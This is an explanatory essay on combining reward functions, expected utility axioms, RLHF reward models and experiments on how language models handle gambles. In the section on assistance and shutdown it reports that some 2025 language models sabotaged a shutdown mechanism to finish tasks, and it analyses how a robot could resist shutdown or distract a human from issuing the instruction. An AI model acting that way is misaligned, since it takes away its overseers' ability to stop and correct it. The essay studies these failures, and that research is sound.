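Constraints and priorities are two ways of combining several reward functions into one ranking of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the policies' expected returns under each separate reward. If some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies in an environment, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards with fixed weights. Therefore, if a rule isn't equivalent to a weighted sum, no scalar Markov reward can reproduce its ranking.

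This resembles a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the preferences of the group and of each member satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate had to prove more, because a fixed environment offers only some of the possible lotteries and can have infinitely many histories.

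Two objectives are enough to see which axiom each common rule violates. The pairs in the table are expected returns:

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | none | |
| Maximise the lower of the two returns | independence | (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, but an even mixture beats both |
| Count how many returns reach 0.5 | independence and continuity | (1, 0) scores 1, but no mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) does |
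| Maximise one return subject to a limit on the other | independence and continuity | the deliveries above |
| Strict priority for the first return | continuity | any chance of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) beats a certain (0, 1) |
| Prefer only what is better on both | completeness | (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no ranking |

The example for the counting rule shows the continuity failure. Independence also fails, because (1, 0) scores 1 and (0, 0) scores 0, but mixing each with a 60% chance of (0, 0) gives two lotteries that both score 0. Independence requires the mixture containing (1, 0) to remain strictly preferred.

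The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, since a Markov reward can always make any given deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate want the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, but a designer may not need every pair of bad policies in the right order.

They also describe goals that no rule in the table covers. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, whether or not it ever goes back. They call such tasks modal and prove that Markov rewards typically can't express them. The problem arises before the axioms apply, because a ranking of lotteries over histories doesn't take into account actions the agent could have taken but didn't. A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state from which the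 agent can't return, but must identify those states again for each new environment.

Scalar Markov rewards have no single obvious replacement. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. Reward machines, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic (a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always") can each express a task that the other two can't. A few very general formalisms can express everything the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general.

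Some of the 17 are closer to expected utility than they look. A temporal-logic objective is to maximise the probability that a formula is true of the history. This objective satisfies independence, as does maximising the probability of beating a fixed target. The only difficulty is that no Markov reward on the original states can express it.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a weighted sum can fail to have a Markov reward if the objectives discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, which grew out of a 2022 workshop paper with Bailey and Ba, uses the example of a procrastinator. Each day she either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. She values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

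| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

Playing for one day is best. But the next day she faces the same table, so she plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. He assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the objectives' values. If two futures are equally good for work but not for play, their combined values differ only because of play, so a one-day delay must shrink that difference by play's discount factor, 0.5. If they are instead equally good for play but not for work, the same delay must shrink the difference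 by work's factor, 0.9, so no single discount factor can work for the combined value.

Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. Suppose a day of play is worth 0.5 at the start and a day of work 0.3, and the weight on play shrinks by a factor of 0.5 each day while the weight on work shrinks by a factor of 0.9. Valued from the start, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent should work from then on. If the state also records how far each objective's weight has shrunk, which takes only one extra number per objective, a Markov reward on this larger state gives the right choice every day.

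When the objectives belong to different people, the solution can increasingly favor the more patient person. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob. If Alice's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, her weight relative to his falls to about 0.003 of its starting value after ten steps. The robot is consistent, but it soon works almost entirely for Bob. Pitis also proposes a scheme that gives up some dynamic consistency to treat people who come later more fairly.

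### Options that nobody can rank

All these rules except the last one in the table produce a complete ranking. Completeness is a strong demand, and Abel and colleagues mention one philosopher's reason for doubting it, which is that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

A missing comparison is different from indifference. Suppose a taxi company prefers neither a safe, slow route nor a quick, riskier one. If it is indifferent, making the slow route one minute faster would lead it to prefer that route. If it can't compare the two, it would prefer the improved slow route to the old one but still couldn't rank it against the quick one.

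In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, even without completeness, independence and a suitable form of continuity guarantee a utility function that gives A a higher expected value than B whenever A is strictly better. However, a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. An agent that maximises such a function never acts against the person's preferences, but it ranks options the person hasn't compared in a way they never endorsed. A later version of the theory uses a set of utility functions, and A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected value. This preserves the missing comparisons, but it doesn't tell the agent how to choose between options that can't be compared.

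Missing comparisons can leave an agent worse off over time. An agent might swap the improved slow route for the quick one, then the quick one for the old slow route. Neither swap is for a worse option than the one it holds, but the agent ends up with a worse route than it started with. A rule against taking any option worse than one it has already given up prevents this, but makes its choices depend on the past.

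### The argument from assistance and shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems have to give up both completeness and continuity. ("Non-Archimedean" here means that one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, as in a lexicographic ranking.)

Their case against completeness starts from a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The robot can carry out a new plan, keep the status quo, or defer to the human, who then decides. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Suppose instead that she picks the better option nine times in ten, and the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 and the status quo 6. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, which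 is less than 10, so the robot carries out the plan without deferring to her.

Suppose the human has two utility functions, say for accuracy and kindness, and is forced to choose between options that she can't compare. She may weigh the two differently each time and so contradict herself. The robot then treats her as error-prone, although she is perfectly rational, and if it has no uncertainty about her utility, it stops deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that she must be free to answer that the options are incomparable. They then prove that, with a rational human, no alternative is clearly better than deferring.

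The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. If no alternative is clearly better than deferring, the robot may defer, but it doesn't have to. When the plan and the status quo are incomparable, going ahead isn't clearly worse than deferring either. The robot's certainty is also much of the reason it doesn't defer. Suppose instead that it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and that the status quo is worth 4. Even if the human misjudges the plan one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.5 and going ahead is worth 5. Uncertainty is therefore enough to make this robot defer, even though it has a single complete utility function.

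Benavoli and colleagues argue against continuity using the example of a robot that should shut down when told to and otherwise get on with its tasks. They cite experiments in which several 2025 language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If the human's preferences about shutdown and about tasks are independent, the robot's utility is a task value plus a bonus for obeying the instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. With tasks worth 10 each and a bonus of 100, a robot with eleven tasks left gets more utility by resisting shutdown. Any larger finite bonus also fails once enough tasks remain, and an infinite one makes all obedient plans equally good. They therefore put obedience on the first level of a lexicographic utility and tasks on the second.

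This shows that no finite bonus works for every number of tasks, but not that every safe robot needs two levels. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, all future tasks together are worth at most 100, so a bonus of 101 at the moment of choice is enough to outweigh them. But a finite bonus can't rule out small gambles, such as accepting a slightly lower chance of obeying in return for more task reward.

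Benavoli and colleagues raise the opposite worry about lexicographic rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with "do not kill" as its top priority may refuse to fetch coffee by car. They think shutdown is easier to handle than "do not kill" because the instruction is clear and its consequences are manageable. Their model also assumes that the robot simply chooses whether to obey. But a real shutdown mechanism can fail, and a robot with these priorities would put any improvement in the mechanism's reliability, however small, ahead of all its other work.

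Their model also takes the human's instruction as given. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. A robot that receives no shutdown instruction and carries on gets (1, 10), while one that is told to shut down and obeys gets (1, 0). The robot never disobeys, but it would rather not receive the instruction, so it has a reason to distract the human. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now in order to manipulate the button later. Such manipulation is a large part of the shutdown problem as Thornley describes it.

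They also agree with critics who find the independence axiom too strong for human preferences. They learn a score for each act directly, so the score doesn't have to be an average over outcomes. But a robot that learns preferences without independence also inherits the planning problems that come with those preferences.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the broadest defence of scalar reward in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning, as serving the maximisation of that reward. They regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to special cases.

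Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this solution isn't general. The dispute is partly about a sentence they quote from the original paper, which says that a scalar reward can express weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. The claim about weighted combinations is true if the objectives share a discount rate, but by Skalse and Abate's theorem these are also the only combinations a Markov reward can represent. Pitis's procrastinator example shows that some trade-offs over time need extra memory. A risk-averse utility of the total return usually needs the running total in the state, and CVaR isn't the expected value of any fixed utility function.

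Both sides can be partly right because they address different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask what could produce intelligence. An agent that maximises a simple reward in a rich enough environment might learn to perceive, plan and cooperate, whether or not that reward expresses everything its owner wants. Vamplew and colleagues' objection matters most for the owner. If she wants a strict limit on harm but encodes it as a penalty, the agent will cause harm whenever the reward for it is large enough.

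*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues from biology that completeness fails for the ultimate goal of living things, which is to persist and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. That seems right, but it compares different organisms, not the options that one organism faces. A grasshopper could have a complete ranking of its own possible futures even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

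Their second argument concerns needs such as temperature and food. They concede that having many needs doesn't by itself rule out scalar reward, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record which is most urgent. In their view, the lethal limits on bodily needs are harder to capture. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" faces a constrained problem, and its best policy may be to forage with probability one half. Such a goal does violate independence, as in the delivery example.

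But a lethal limit can apply to each outcome rather than to an average. Suppose a bird needs five units of food to survive the night and maximises its probability of finding at least that much. Because the target is fixed, this goal satisfies independence, and it can make the bird gamble when food is short and play safe when it has enough. The violation appears only if the bird can take risks up to a fixed total, and Hamidi and Deacon don't show that animals have such a limit.

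## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning fit the theorem?

A language model first learns to continue text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it so that its answers earn more reward. For any question, the model draws its answer at random from a distribution over answers, so training chooses a lottery, as it does for the can-collecting robot. Whether that choice fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depends on where the reward numbers come from and what the training objective adds to them. How the finished model chooses between gambles is a separate question that has to be answered by experiment.

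### Where the reward scale comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number r, to these choices. The usual formula is Bradley–Terry:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

An answer whose r is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of comparisons between them. A lead of 2 should win 88%, and a lead of 3 should win 95%. Training then raises the average of r over the answers the model samples, and so uses r as a utility.

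The raters whose judgments train a reward model never compare lotteries. In the theorem, the differences in utility between outcomes come from the probabilities at which a person is indifferent between a lottery and a sure outcome. A reward model based on Bradley–Terry infers these differences from how often raters disagree. It assumes that people disagree more when two answers are closer in value, but that assumption fails when an important difference is hard to see.

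Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. One answer gives the correct dose, one tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and one gives a wrong dose. Two groups of raters compare them:

| Raters | Correct dose beats "ask a pharmacist" | "Ask a pharmacist" beats wrong dose | r for wrong, pharmacist, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 88% | 73% | 0, 1, 3 |
| Nurses | 73% | 88% | 0, 2, 3 |

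Both groups rank the answers in the same order. If the language model is unsure of the dose, it can guess, with an even chance of being right, or refer the user to a pharmacist. Guessing has a mean reward of 1.5 on both scales. Referring the user earns 1 on the lay scale and 2 on the nurses' scale, so the first reward model trains the language model to guess and the second trains it to refer the user.

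Either scale could be badly wrong. If the user would want a guess only when it was at least 99% likely to be right, the pharmacist answer should score 2.97. More comparisons of single answers would not reveal such an error, because they can test whether the formula predicts disagreement correctly but not whether disagreement measures utility.

When a program checks each answer and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is the probability of being right. With only these two outcomes, any scale that puts right above wrong ranks the lotteries the same way. If the program also gives partial credit or a score for "I don't know", the choice of scale can change the ranking.

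### Bonuses for randomness

Developers often add a term to the mean reward, commonly an entropy bonus, (1/β)·H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a). The entropy H is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and log n for one that picks each of n actions with equal probability. A larger β makes the bonus smaller.

If two answers each have a reward of 1 and β is 1, always giving either one is worth 1, but tossing a coin between them is worth 1.69. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either, so the bonus violates it.

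Language-model training more often uses a penalty for straying from a reference model π₀, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is

Σ π(a)r(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

and the best policy makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a)·exp(βr(a)). If the reference model picks evenly between the two answers, always giving the same one costs 0.69 and leaves a value of 0.31, while tossing a coin costs nothing and keeps the full 1. The coin toss beats both of its parts again. No fixed utility function over answers can reproduce this, because the penalty for an answer depends on how likely the policy was to give it.

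Breaking independence made backward planning fail for CVaR, so it may be surprising that agents with an entropy bonus can plan backwards without trouble. They use the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

The ordinary Bellman equation takes the highest Q-value, and the version with the bonus takes a smoothed maximum. This version works because the bonus depends only on the agent's own action probabilities in each state. When the environment determines the next state, the agent still averages the values of the possible next states, as the independence axiom requires.

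### Independence for chance, other axioms for choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, turns this difference into a set of axioms. He applies independence only to base prospects, each of which is a state together with a deterministic plan, so that all the randomness comes from the environment. Separate axioms govern the agent's own random choices:

- **Expected utility.** The agent's ranking of lotteries over base prospects satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
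- **Dynamic consistency.** Taking an action doesn't change how the agent ranks later plans.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** For the policy, the ratio π(a)/π(b) depends only on the difference Q(a) − Q(b). For the value, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed from the menu.
- **Monotonicity.** Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

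The first two axioms supply the reward and the discount, as in Pitis's 2019 paper. They cover only deterministic plans, so he also assumes that the agent averages over next states in the same way when it will choose its actions in those states at random. When there are at least three actions and the discounts are below 1, an agent satisfies the IIA and monotonicity axioms if and only if, for some β > 0, its values obey the soft Bellman equation and it follows the softmax policy, in which π(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a)).

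The proof starts with the policy. Write ψ(d) for the ratio between two actions' probabilities when their Q-values differ by d. The ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, which gives the softmax. The equation requires a third action, so with only two actions many other increasing functions would also work. IIA therefore doesn't imply the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models trained on pairs.

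The value comes next. Let f(p) be the value the agent loses when an action with probability p disappears. Pitis builds a menu of three actions by adding the second and third in either order, and the total has to be the same both ways. Together with a similar equation for two actions, this leaves only

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

With β = 1, losing an action that the agent picks half the time lowers the value by 0.69, and losing one it rarely picks lowers it by almost nothing. Adding up these amounts over all available actions gives (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), which equals the mean of Q plus the entropy bonus. The last step substitutes this value into the recursion for Q.

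Pitis calls the value part of IIA, which produces the bonus, "a strong assumption". It ties an amount of reward to a probability through a single function that has to work for every menu. An agent that averages its actions' values can't satisfy it, because if the agent has n equally good actions, losing one leaves the average unchanged, whether that action's probability was 1/2 or 1/100. Pitis gives two replacements for the assumption but shows that they are equivalent given the other assumptions.

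An ordinary maximiser instead violates monotonicity, which requires the second-best action to be more likely than the third-best, because it never picks either. Pitis concludes that the choice between the two Bellman equations depends on whether the designer wants the agent to value its own ability to choose. He acknowledges that his axioms don't explain why choice would be valuable, so a designer who doesn't already consider it valuable has little reason to accept them.

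Near-duplicate answers are a practical problem for the softmax. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the softmax gives those ten 91% of the probability. Paraphrases also increase the bonus. With β = 1, having eleven answers adds 2.40 to the value of having one, while having two adds only 0.69. The nine extra paraphrases therefore add 1.7 to the value without adding any new content, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bonus measures the value of having options. Pitis recommends grouping similar answers and choosing between groups first.

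With the reference-model penalty, by contrast, if the reference model gives the ten paraphrases half of its probability in total, equal rewards leave them with half. The value is then the common reward, with nothing added for having a choice. Pitis suggests a version of IIA for this objective whose ratio also includes π₀, but his theorem doesn't cover it.

The size of the rewards matters under either objective, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number without changing which options are preferred. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the bonus or penalty a tenth as large relative to the rewards, unless the developer also divides β by ten. Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the reward scale, and Pitis points out that developers who tune both are tuning one more setting than they need.

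### What happens when models face gambles?

The penalty affects how training scores a policy, but it doesn't determine what the trained model will output when a user offers it a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, using a noise model similar to Bradley–Terry. They then added lotteries as options, fitted utilities to them, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes.

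This tests independence, the axiom that makes a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap between the two shrank as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The same trend held when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, with a correlation of −0.68 between gap and score. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of triples. However, the shrinking gap doesn't show that models satisfy independence exactly, and these models are almost two years old.

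Older models mostly did not fit the theorem in direct tests. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested a version of GPT-3.5 on the Allais choices, and the model violated independence in the opposite direction from people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on six classic preference questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which expected utility rules out, on one question, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Telling models to act as rational investors who use expected utility helped only modestly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of the small model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct over the probability triangle, and neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory fit them.

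Models that reason before they answer come much closer to maximising expected payoff. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles similar to Kahneman and Tversky's. They varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain itself, and asked each version ten times. Some versions gave lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the odds. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

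Order and framing also had little effect on reasoning models but a strong effect on conversational models. Conversational models moved much further from expected payoff when they saw past payoffs instead of odds. Comparisons of open models with the same origins suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the differences between the two types.

Maximising expected payoff satisfies independence, but three pairs of gambles can't establish that a model always maximises expected payoff. Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula with one parameter for risk and one for distorting probabilities, where 1 means no distortion. The distortion parameter was 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, and the formula predicted both models' choices almost perfectly. Taken literally, these values mean that both models violate independence, but there are probably too few gambles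 to estimate the parameters reliably, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as precise.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms and found that models complied with them more when they could think first. Their test of independence is weak because they prompted models to maximise their money, so a model could pass by following the instruction. In the published example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both. The first offers a larger prize at the same odds. An agent that maximised CVaR would never prefer the second, so passing this item is not evidence that a model maximises expected utility.

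An Allais test on a current model also has to allow for random sampling, because noisy answers alone can look like a violation of independence, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss for people. Suppose a model satisfies independence but answers by softmax with β = 1. If the safe option's expected utility is higher by 2, the model chooses it 88% of the time. Dividing all the chances of winning by four reduces the difference to 0.5, and the model then chooses the safe option only 62% of the time. Even a reversal that isn't caused by noise doesn't show which axiom the model violates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization (2026)* describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, in which the Allais chooser keeps independence and gives up the assumption that all options are comparable.

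*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that both open and leading models satisfied Pitis's axiom for choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), less well than the other axioms tested. The models did respect stochastic dominance, which means they favoured gambles with better chances of better results. The largest violations of IIA came from models with a strong bias towards a particular answer label.

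### How cautious are recent models?

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent measurements. Its main study covers nine models. In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount at which it switches is its certainty equivalent. The offers come in whole tokens, so a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but accepts 10 gets an estimate of 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

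They varied who would receive the tokens. In a separate test, they offered even gambles that paid half of some average amount or one and a half times that amount, with averages from $10 to $10 million. The last column shows how much of the average each model would give up for certainty:

| Model | Tokens for itself | For a person | For another AI | Given up, from $10 to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
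| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | about 5% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 10% to 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% to about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | about 5% to 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | never more than 4% from neutral |

Nothing in the table violates the axiom. Someone with logarithmic utility for money, a standard economic model of a person, would give up 13% in these dollar gambles, about as much as Opus 5 does at $10 million. A utility function can also treat a token for a person and a token for an AI as different outcomes. Every gamble in the study has even odds, so the study measures caution but doesn't test independence, which would require varying the probabilities.

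Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details matter, using 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences, along with changes of order and format. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved, with a largest shift of 0.19 tokens. Opus 5 moved by 0.95 when the order of the options changed and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure offers came together or one at a time. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures are spreads, so it is the least stable.)

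The full-size GPT models became more stable and more risk-neutral over time. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes happened because newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. That calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Most older models could already do the arithmetic, but the story more often led them to choose against it. Among GPT answers that followed the expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one.

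Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A safety filter appears to cause the refusals, so they are poor evidence that the model finds the options incomparable.

Stable choices between gambles also don't guarantee a single ranking. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and in separate calls named a selling price for each. The choice and the prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

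Many of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, so if a model answered at random, its choices and prices would disagree about half the time, equally often in each direction. At the highest settings, however, models chose the safe gamble and priced the risky one higher in 25.4% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5.3%. The theorem assumes a single ranking of lotteries, but these models could rank them differently depending on whether they were choosing or pricing.

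### What would a good fit reveal about a model's goals?

If a model's choices fit expected utility, an observer can predict how it will choose between new gambles. But the axioms allow bad goals as well as good ones, as Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality*. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that a perfectly coherent model could have.

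Andrews proposes penalizing incoherence during training, which would need no human labels because a program can check the model's answers against each other. Such a penalty could make a model's choices consistent, but good goals would have to come from somewhere else. He also advises testing consistency within one assigned role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model's answers as a weather forecaster and as an investor should agree. A utility function fitted this way may describe the role better than it describes the model. Tak and colleagues found that a prompt describing mild fear was enough to stop models from gambling at all.

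Risk neutrality about tokens is especially weak evidence about goals, because the model maximises whatever quantity the prompt mentions, as a student does in a textbook exercise. A certainty equivalent also measures attitude to risk only if the agent wants more of the thing on offer. In the autonomy scenario, a model could accept the right to make 14% of its decisions without review, or take an even gamble between 80% and 10%. Opus 5 took the 14%, although the gamble's mean is 45%, and Mikaelson and colleagues count this as strong risk aversion. But Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake, and an agent that wanted less autonomy would also turn the gamble down, even if it weren't cautious.

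Opus 5's explanation may not describe the real cause of its choice either, and its answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do with real permissions. Mikaelson and colleagues cite work in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to their behaviour as agents. They leave it to later research to test whether caution about tokens predicts anything about cheating on a task or evading oversight.
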